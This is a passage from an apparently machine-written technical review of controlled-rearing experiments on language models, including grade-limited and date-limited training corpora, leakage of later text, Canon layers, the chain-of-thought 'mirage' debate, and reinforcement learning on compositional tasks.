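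2. Gemini 3 Flash sorted a sample of pages into primary school, middle school, high school and beyond. It judged each page several times, and ties went to the higher level. Labeling the whole collection this way would have cost about $46 million.
3. They therefore trained two cheaper classifiers to imitate Gemini's labels. A fast one came first, and a slower, stronger one then checked about 266 million pages.
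4. A pattern search removed pages with notation such as exponents, square roots and integrals, about 0.1 percent of what was left.
5. They scored each term by comparing how often it occurs above and below the boundary, and removed pages containing high-scoring terms. A term eight times as common above the boundary scores log₂ 8, or 3.

The filter is designed to remove too much rather than too little. On 460 passages from graded school materials, it rejected everything above Grade 5 but also about 65 percent of the primary-school text. On another graded collection, it kept about 150 of 6,000 passages meant for Grades 6 to 10 (2.48 percent). Li and colleagues read these and found that most were scraps of web pages or simple stories. They considered only three clearly too advanced, and one of those was about fractions, which US schools introduce before Grade 6.

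The share of the finished corpus that is too advanced depends on both these error rates and the mix of web pages being filtered, most of which are written for older readers. Suppose that 50,000 of every million pages are at primary-school level and the filter keeps 35 percent of them, or 17,500. If it keeps 0.05 percent of the other 950,000, or 475, those pages make up 2.6 percent of the finished corpus.

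Searching the finished corpus is more informative. Li and colleagues looked for 126 phrases from the standards for Grade 6 and above, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", and 0.09 percent of passages contained at least one. That share is small, but those passages contain about 80 million tokens if they are of average length. The search would also miss a page that explains an idea without using the official phrase.

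Gemini also generated about 9 percent of the text for the last phase of training by rewriting other material to fit the Grade 5 limit. Like the dialogues GPT-4 generated for Feng and colleagues, this text may contain patterns from beyond the limit.

### Results by grade

The resulting model, LittleLearner, has 5 billion parameters and took 100 hours to train on eight graphics processors. Its control model learned from unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the control described the thought experiment, while LittleLearner answered that it "is a cat with two faces". LittleLearner also described E = mc², with no sign of uncertainty, as the name of a mathematical constant and of a character from Star Wars.

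The main test used math problems generated for each item in the US standards, up to Grade 8. The problems above Grade 5 were no harder to read than the others, so difficult wording can't explain a lower score. LittleLearner roughly matched its control up to Grade 5, and the gap then widened gradually. The researchers tried several ways of closing it:

| Change | Effect up to Grade 5 | Effect in Grades 6 to 8 |
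|---|---|---|
| Increasing the model from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters | Large improvement | Some improvement in Grades 6 and 7, almost none in Grade 8 |
| Post-training with reinforcement learning | Improvement | Small improvement, much less than the control's |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 34.0% to 36.8% | 6.0% to 5.9% |
| An explanation of the method in the prompt | No improvement | No improvement |

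At the smallest size, LittleLearner did better than its control on primary-school problems. A small model has little capacity, and LittleLearner used none of it to learn calculus.

Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining filter, not any of these later changes, sets the upper limit on what the model can do. That is a fair description of their results, but their attempts to raise the limit were modest.

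Post-training began with 634,000 math and reading questions with answers (about 46 million tokens), all at primary-school level, so at this stage the model saw no solved Grade 8 problems. Reinforcement learning then ran in segments of 150 to 300 steps, using a method called GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so between segments the researchers narrowed the training set to problems that the model had solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts.

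One version of LittleLearner practiced on primary-school problems and another on problems from all grades, and the two did equally well. They may have ended up practicing much the same skills, because the second version's practice would have excluded most of the problems it could not solve at all, as is standard.

The explanations in the prompts also avoided letters for unknown numbers and words such as "variable", so the model never got an ordinary algebra lesson. Li and colleagues describe writing worked examples for 43 primary-school standards, so it is unclear what examples came with the Grade 8 questions. The format of the examples also mattered more than anything the model learned from them. Its score on primary-school problems fell to 17.0 percent when the examples showed only equations and to 9.2 percent when they showed only answers.

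The control also did poorly on these problems. In a side experiment, 2-billion-parameter versions of both models processed numbers one digit at a time instead of in larger chunks. The control's score on problems above Grade 5 rose from 4.6 to 10.3 percent, and LittleLearner's rose from 1.1 to 1.8 percent. The way a model processes numbers can therefore affect its score as much as some of the changes in the table, but LittleLearner still scored lower than the control.

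With 1,024 attempts per problem, LittleLearner did solve some Grade 8 problems. Li and colleagues report in one place that it solved fewer than half as many as the control, and in another that it solved about two-thirds as many. Its score stopped rising after about 100 attempts, which they take as evidence that it had no more hidden ability to find. Only the final number had to be right, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses.

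None of these experiments tested whether LittleLearner could learn Grade 8 math from a textbook. Li and colleagues suggest that later work could test a version of this by introducing negative numbers or algebra after the first phase of training and measuring how many examples the model needs.

### Harder division, better scores

LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers. US schools teach one-digit divisors in Grade 4 and two-digit divisors in Grade 5, because the written method for two-digit divisors builds on the method for one-digit divisors. The control didn't follow the school order either, so the filter didn't cause this.

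Li and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible explanation is that larger divisors give shorter answers. For example, 8,694 divided by 7 is 1,242, but divided by 42 it is 207. A pupil working on paper finds the second problem harder because each step involves multiples of 42. But a model that writes its answer digit by digit has one fewer digit to get wrong in the second problem. Comparing problems with answers of equal length would test this explanation.

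Other parts of the curriculum also don't match what is difficult for a model. One Grade 6 standard requires fluency in arithmetic that pupils already know, and a test that checks only answers can't measure fluency. Another was meant to test simple equations, but the generated problems were Grade 3 subtraction, such as finding how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414, and the researchers dropped the standard from the test. In Grade 7, LittleLearner did better on decimal problems told as stories than on the same kind of arithmetic written only in numbers, while the control did about equally well on both.

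A school grade is therefore a reasonable way to describe the text a model was trained on, but a poor measure of how hard a problem will be for it. The drop in score after Grade 5 is informative mainly because the control, which was trained on unrestricted text, dropped much less. Li and colleagues warn against treating LittleLearner as a digital 12-year-old.

### A model that stops in 1930

A cutoff date is easier to define than a grade level. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

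They also trained a second model on ordinary web text, with the same architecture and amount of computing. talkie did about as well as this model on basic language and number tasks but worse on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap.

Scanning errors may account for some of the remaining gap between talkie and its twin. Nobody published digital text in 1930, so software had to read every page from a scan, and it often garbled words. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-read and human-typed copies of the same old texts. For the same amount of computing, the machine-read text was only 30 percent as effective as the typed text, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern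 facts. The texts used to train talkie and its twin therefore differ in quality and subject matter as well as date, and comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Learning Python from a few examples

A model that has never read about digital computers can't have memorized any programs. Levine and colleagues used such models, in several sizes, to test in-context learning. They gave each model a standard set of Python problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed to succeed only once.

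The models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on web text, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt, as one would expect from models whose only examples of Python were in the prompt. Such a model can copy the form of a function in the prompt, and its training text included simple arithmetic, but it had no examples of how programmers combine steps to solve a longer problem.

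In its most interesting success, talkie wrote the decoder for a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. To write the decoder, talkie copied this function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions.

The result has simpler explanations. A model that copies the function with small random changes might produce the correct function by chance in 100 attempts. A model might also link "decode" with doing the opposite, and plus with minus, without working out what the function does.

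A second cipher would help to separate these. Suppose the encoder swaps each letter for its mirror image in the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y. This cipher undoes itself, so the correct decoder is an exact copy of the encoder, and swapping signs gives the wrong decoder. Plain copying fails on the first cipher, so a model that usually gets both right must be responding to what the functions do.

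### How later text gets in

Some later text seems to have got into talkie's training data, although Levine and colleagues call date-limited models "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie gave Franklin Roosevelt's name and a list of New Deal laws. The name could be a good guess, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but the laws could not. The announcement attributes this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the final model in another. The final model could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a *Nature* article, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

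The researchers used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases. Such documents can end up in a collection of old text because a library has recorded the wrong date or a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book.

They also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Average surprise increased for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s. This shows that the date limit had an effect, but not that it excluded all later text, since the average rose even though the model had information about the war.

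None of this leaked knowledge concerns computers, and the weak Python results suggest that little code leaked into the training data. Leakage matters for a test only if the leaked material helps with that test. Researchers therefore have to search for relevant material for each test rather than rely on one general check.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports a much more detailed audit of 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Among about 4,000 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, 13 came from lending collections of modern, in-copyright editions, and none of the 13 could be identified from the catalog's date field.

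Searching for modern words and dates produced false alarms. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan described in 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had misread the year 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989. However, some modern translations of older works passed as period text because one library classifies works by literary period.

Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the training corpus. This estimate is more useful than an assurance that nothing got through, because readers can judge whether that much leakage could explain a result. The largest of the Polish models, with 349 million parameters, was much worse at predicting vocabulary from after 1918 than older vocabulary, with a gap of about 3.1 bits per byte of text. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

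### Post-training with modern models

Modern material can also enter after pretraining, when researchers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the model's replies and trained the model to favor the replies Claude preferred. The average rating Claude gave the model for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they trained the model on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

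This training changed the model's style as well as its skill. Afterward, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern web article. The programmer Willison (2026, *Introducing talkie*) is interested in models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text, and thinks the base model qualifies but the chat version doesn't. The distinction also matters for controlled rearing, because only the base model can show what a model can learn from old text alone. The chat version's answers may partly reflect Claude's influence.

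In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They tried to keep modern language out of its conversational training by limiting each answer to words from a particular passage of period text, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with these answers. After training on those, TypewriterLM wrote the questions for about 288,000 more answers. A modern model then selected which pairs to keep, so some modern influence remains, but much less than if Claude had written the answers.

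### Could a model discover relativity?

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test of general intelligence. Researchers would train a model on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

talkie can't take this test, because people had been writing about the theory for 15 years by the end of 1930. TypewriterLM's cutoff is closer, but its text is in English and Einstein published in German. This makes a difference because he had already published one of the theory's founding ideas in 1907: that a person in a closed elevator couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. A corpus of everything written by 1911 would include that idea, while an English corpus might not.

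Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as the elevator thought experiment. The model mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics language that showed little grasp of how the ideas fit together. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets.

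That answer may have come from the training text. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes suggested that the newly discovered X-rays consist of many independent pulses, and a model trained on the science of the 1890s could have applied his description to light. Searching the training text for similar wording would show whether this is likely.

There are two other reasons to be careful with such successes. By describing the elevator, Hla supplied an idea that took Einstein years to find and develop, which left the model less to discover. Readers also know what Einstein found, so out of many vague or wrong replies they will naturally pick the one that resembles the right theory, even if the model had no more reason to give it than the others.

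Some researchers doubt that language models could pass even with more training. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind divides discovery into forming new premises and working out what follows from them. He argues that general relativity is a good example because Einstein had very little data to generalize from. He thinks a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences of new premises but is "structurally incapable" of forming them, and that it would need a simulated physical world to learn from.

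In May 2026, four months after Zahavy's paper, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions. He added that the system still built on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Einstein also built on earlier ideas, so the disagreement is partly about how large a step must be to count as a jump.

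### What a small model's failure would show

Hla's result can't settle the question, because the model fails at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues tested it and several others on multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where guessing would score about 25 percent:

| Model | Parameters | Latest text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
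| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions cover later science, which puts the models trained on older text at a disadvantage, but the best of them is still only somewhat better than GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. A model that guesses on school science would fail to discover relativity whether or not language models in general can form new premises.

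A success would be much more informative than a failure. If a small model derived the theory from a clean corpus, that would prove that the text and the learner were sufficient. But the standard for a clean corpus would have to be very high, because one modern introduction to an old physics book could contain the central idea.

A twin trained on web text would make failures easier to interpret. The twin has read about relativity, so it can't be tested on discovery, but researchers could give both models the premises and ask what follows, such as whether gravity should bend light. If the twin can't work out the answer in writing despite its advantages, the problem is the models' size rather than the date of their text. If both models can work it out but the one trained on older text never proposes the premises by itself, that would be some evidence for Zahavy's view.

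Larger historical models would help, but old text is limited. The two more recent models, TypewriterLM and the Polish one, are both smaller than talkie. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a GPT-3-level model that they hoped to release that summer. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By a common rule of thumb, which Kocur also uses, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a trillion tokens would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text than that.

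## How far the results extend to frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments are even smaller than Hla's. Frontier models have many more parameters and much more training text, and companies train them further after pretraining. Whether a result from small models applies to them depends partly on the kind of result.

### Four kinds of claim

Some experiments show what a model can learn from a given set of data. Othello-GPT, for example, learned from lists of moves to track the color of every disc. A larger model of the same design could represent whatever the smaller one learned, so it should be able to learn the same thing from the same data. To extend the result to a frontier model, which trains on different data, researchers would have to show that its training text gives it similar practice and that its extra capacity doesn't let it memorize instead.

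Failures are harder to extend to frontier models, because more parameters, more varied data or longer training might remove them. Wang and colleagues' transformers learned to combine invented facts only long after they had fit their training data, so anyone who had stopped training earlier would have reported a failure. A proof can rule this out. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they train on. Without a proof, researchers have to test whether the failure remains after each of these changes.

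Large language models show some of the same distance effects as small transformers on transitive inference, but they could produce them in a different way. To show that the mechanism is the same, researchers would have to find it inside the larger model, alter it, and check that the answers change as predicted. Researchers have tested Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board this way.

Some experiments find quantitative laws, such as Allen-Zhu and Li's limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They measured it in models with up to 500 million parameters, so applying it to a model with a trillion extrapolates 2,000 times beyond the largest one tested. The larger model's training also has to meet the same conditions as the experiment, such as how often each fact appears and how much of the text is useless. The best check is to predict the figure for a larger model and then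 train that model.

### Small-model predictions tested at 8 billion parameters

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, posted in November 2026, is the most demanding test so far of whether the results extend to larger models. It checks predictions about model design that came from models with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on invented tasks. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000.

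Most of the predictions concerned Canon layers. In an ordinary transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, even when a token needs something from the one just before it. A Canon layer provides a direct route, by adding a weighted sum of the activity at the current token and the three before it:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, and each w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later just "Ada". A Canon layer can copy information about the first "Ada" to the position of "Quill". When the model reaches the second "Ada", attention can use that information to find "Quill". Canon layers add at most 0.15 percent to a transformer's parameters.

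Some of the other predictions concerned linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. The table shows the outcomes of four of the predictions.

| Prediction from models under 100 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
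| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Matched, but all differences were within noise | Matched to within 0.3 points on a benchmark average |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving information from their context | Some evidence | Clear evidence |
| Linear models learn retrieval in several steps more slowly than transformers | All models failed | Almost all models were near chance |

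At 8 billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers needed about 28 percent fewer training tokens to reach the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When the models had to recall one of five birth years scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best linear model of that size was right 68.2 percent of the time, while both transformers were right more than 97 percent.

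The middle column shows that tests at intermediate scale can mislead. Researchers who had tried Canon layers only on 100 billion tokens would probably have concluded that the layers don't help. The small models were better predictors because their training included many examples of the skills being compared.

The test has some weaknesses. Allen-Zhu trained each transformer at two learning rates rather than with several random seeds. The version with Canon layers also used a different position encoding, so the gain can't be attributed to the Canon layers alone. Still, the predictions came before the large runs, and the ones the runs could test mostly held.

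### Ranking designs and predicting abilities

The fourth prediction went untested because the models could barely do the task. In Allen-Zhu's version, the prompt gave the birth years of three people and matched each with a new person born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one of the new people, which required finding the link and then the year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 percent, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. All the other models scored within 5 percentage points of guessing.

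Yet a transformer with Canon layers and fewer than 100 million parameters came close to perfect accuracy on an invented task that also required multi-step retrieval. It trained on many examples of that task, whereas the large models trained on web text, which apparently offers little practice of this kind. So even if a small model can learn something, a larger one won't necessarily have learned it.

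It is easier to predict which of two model designs will perform better than to predict what a model can abstract. Two designs trained on the same data have the same gaps in their training, so the prediction only requires their ranking to stay the same at larger scale. Predicting an ability requires getting the level of performance right, which depends on what the data contain.

The low scores can't be extended to frontier models either. The models tested were base models with no post-training, and they had to answer immediately, without worked examples. The frontier models in Greenblatt's tests answered many two-step questions immediately, even though they had to recall the facts from memory. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, arguing that such skills are difficult to teach later. This is plausible, but none of the 64 runs tested it.

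### Ten experiments in one training run

Few researchers can afford a separate large training run for every question. Bordt and Pawelczyk's method puts several experiments into one run, which makes it cheaper to test whether results from small models extend to larger ones. They tried it on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Five of their ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main results.

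In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk followed up a study of GPT-2 models trained only on artificial grade-school math problems. Those models could solve problems that needed more steps than any in their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead used ordinary training text and replaced just 0.09 percent of it with problems of this kind. The effect was small, but their main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also solved some longer problems, including one that took 11 steps. The ability appeared in models with at least 546 million parameters but not in one with 179 million.

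One experiment's data could change the result of another in the same training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution regardless of which others are present. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs. Instead, they briefly continued training a partly trained model, with one experiment's data making up about 1 percent of the text, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and for all of them together.

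To check that this method can detect interference, the researchers tried it on standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments. However, the method didn't suit one of the ten, which concerned word-for-word memorization, and it could miss effects that build up only over a full training run.

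A successful planted experiment can't show that the planted examples were enough by themselves, because about 98 percent of the training text was ordinary web text. Fully designed corpora don't have this limit. Planting works best with invented facts or rules, which the rest of the text is unlikely to contain.

### The "mirage" dispute

A disagreement that began in 2025 shows how much can go wrong when researchers extend a failure from controlled experiments to frontier models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that the step-by-step reasoning language models write before answering is "a brittle mirage" that breaks down on problems unlike those in training. Much of their evidence came from models trained from scratch to transform strings of letters.

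The researchers used two main operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each problem gave a string and two operations to apply in turn, and the model wrote the intermediate string before its answer. The researchers trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, where the models got 0.01 percent of the problems right.

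Suppose a model was never trained to apply the alphabet operation twice. Given ABCD, it should write NOPQ and then ABCD again. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models instead copied the most similar pair of operations from their training, which would produce NOPQ and then OPQN. They got the intermediate string right every time but the final answer almost always wrong.

This is good evidence that the models learned pairs of operations as units. But the training data contained only three pairs, so little in it required the models to learn anything else. Small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained on 200 relations learned to answer new pairs without writing out any steps.

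The length tests have the same problem. Every training string had four letters, and the models failed completely on strings of three or five. Performance improved when the researchers grouped the training text in a way that exposed the models to varied lengths. A model also quickly learned an unseen pair of operations from further training in which only about 0.015 percent of the data used that pair. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that success depends on familiar patterns, but it also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

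Two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, scored 8.5 percent and 0.01 percent on the new pair after fine-tuning on the same kind of task. But this doesn't test the models as people use them, because the fine-tuning seems to have taught them a fixed format that they applied to everything. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, both models scored zero on problems with only one, which should be easier.

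The paper also gives a mathematical argument:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 to 1. If none of the test problems can occur in training, Δ is 1 and the formula's upper limit on the error is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so both total failure and perfect success are compatible with it. Δ would also be 1 for the new combinations of facts that Wang and colleagues' transformers answered correctly. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) develops a theory in which written steps can make success possible on test problems that share nothing with the training problems.

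Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, makes three main objections: a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, the task involves no choice between approaches, and Zhao and colleagues don't compare the model with people, who also do worse on unfamiliar problems. The objection about size is the least convincing, because they found the same pattern in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The second is stronger, because reasoning models often drop an approach that isn't working and try another, and training on a single fixed procedure gives no practice in doing this. The third is a fair complaint about the word "mirage", but it doesn't explain the models' errors.

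Zhao and colleagues' general point about unfamiliar problems has some support from *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested models on planning routes across simple maps. Accuracy fell on maps unlike those in training, especially when the start and goal were farther apart. Training on several solutions for each map improved accuracy on unfamiliar maps, which again suggests that variety in the training data matters.

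Zhao and colleagues trained models on the two operations in one order, then tested them with the order reversed. The models gave correct answers, because the order does not affect the result, but they wrote the wrong intermediate string. So a model may solve new problems while its written steps inaccurately describe how it reached the answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the same doubt about much larger reasoning models.

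### Size and varied text

Frontier models differ from small models trained from scratch in at least five ways that could remove the small models' failures:

- They are much larger.
- Their training text restates many facts in different words.
- Companies train them with reinforcement learning after pretraining.
- They can write long reasoning before they answer.
- They can use tools, such as programs that search documents or run code.

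Increasing a model's size alone seems to help little when its training data lack practice in the skill being tested. LittleLearner's score on Grade 8 math barely changed as it grew to 5 billion parameters, and even 8-billion-parameter transformers did poorly on questions about shared birth years. Later frontier models answer more two-step questions correctly than earlier ones, but their training data and methods changed as well as their size.

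Restating a fact in different words helps a model retrieve it, but does not by itself teach the model to combine it with another fact. When the training text varied both wording and sentence order, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer questions about invented people. The web text in Allen-Zhu's large runs included passages that a language model had reworded, yet almost all of those models still failed to link two statements.

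### Reinforcement learning on combined problems

There is better evidence for reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a task similar to Zhao and colleagues'. They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model learned to solve new combinations, including combinations of more than two functions. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' models failed.

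Training on the combined problems was essential. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model got better at those functions but couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in math, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, so transfer runs mainly from combined tasks to individual skills.

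Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, offer an explanation. A model that imitates one standard solution per problem always sees certain steps together, so it has no need to separate them. In reinforcement learning it produces many different attempts, and their successes and failures reveal which steps matter. If a useful step occurs in a share p of attempts, its share among the successful ones is higher by

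p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀) / s

Here s₁ and s₀ are the success rates with and without the step, and s is the overall success rate. Suppose the step occurs in 10 percent of attempts and raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent. The overall success rate is then 14 percent, and the step occurs in about 36 percent of successful attempts, so training reinforces it. But if the model never tries the step, p is zero and training cannot reinforce it.

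This fits the results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) for problems that chain four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 percent. When a model had first trained on worked examples of combined problems, its accuracy started at about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50 percent.

Larger models also benefit from training on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of math problems so that the second required the answer to the first. Reinforcement learning on these pairs, rather than on the original problems, raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion.

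It is less clear that reinforcement learning can produce a new method. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both, then trained them on longer puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models that knew only one method leveled off at about 50 to 60 percent accuracy. Those that knew both reached at least 95 percent by learning when to use each, but no new method appeared. Similarly, in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate new combinations of familiar motions, with 60 to 70 percent accuracy, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Both experiments used far less training than a frontier model receives, so frontier models may not have these limits.

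Most of these studies began with models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so they don't count as controlled rearing. They show that reinforcement learning can add something to such a model, but not how much of what it adds depends on examples of combining steps in that text.

### Written reasoning and tools

Some small-model failures disappear when the model writes out its reasoning, because this changes the task. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could barely compare two people's majors directly, but were almost always right if they wrote the majors down first. Writing out steps also helped small transformers with parity. These failures are therefore weak evidence about a frontier model that can reason in writing before it answers, although they still matter when it must answer immediately.

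Tools can also let a model avoid a weakness without overcoming it. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model inside a harness, a program that manages what the model reads and does. The harness kept long documents outside the model's context. The model wrote code to search or divide them, and could pass short pieces to fresh copies of itself.

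After reinforcement learning on only short tasks, this system did well on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training documents had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and the test documents had 2 to 4 million. The model alone often did better than the system on the short training tasks, but improved less on the long ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness works by keeping each call to the model familiar, even when the whole task is new. If so, the network may still handle unfamiliar lengths badly, as Delétang and colleagues' transformers did. The claim that "transformers fail on longer inputs" could then be true of the network but not of the system people use.

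### New proofs from unknown training data

In late 2026, frontier systems produced mathematical proofs that nobody had found before, some of which settled questions that had been open for decades. The systems could not have copied these proofs from their training text, so they can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. A small model's failure on strings of letters is no reason to doubt this.

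A frontier model's proof doesn't show where the ability to produce it came from. The proof may combine familiar steps in a familiar way, combine them in a new way, or introduce a new idea. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which arguments were in the model's training data, which the companies don't publish. They would also need to know which problems the model was trained on with reinforcement learning, how many attempts it made, and what tools it used. Controlled rearing can show that certain data are enough for an ability, but a frontier model's proof shows only that some unidentified combination of data and training was enough.

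Developers could study part of this by adding invented mathematical operations to a frontier model's pretraining text, with each operation defined and practiced only on its own. During reinforcement learning, the model would solve problems that combine half of the operations. Researchers would then test it on combinations of the other half. Success would suggest that the model had learned a general way of combining operations. If it succeeded only when the prompt included the definitions, the difficulty would lie in using the definitions it had stored during pretraining.
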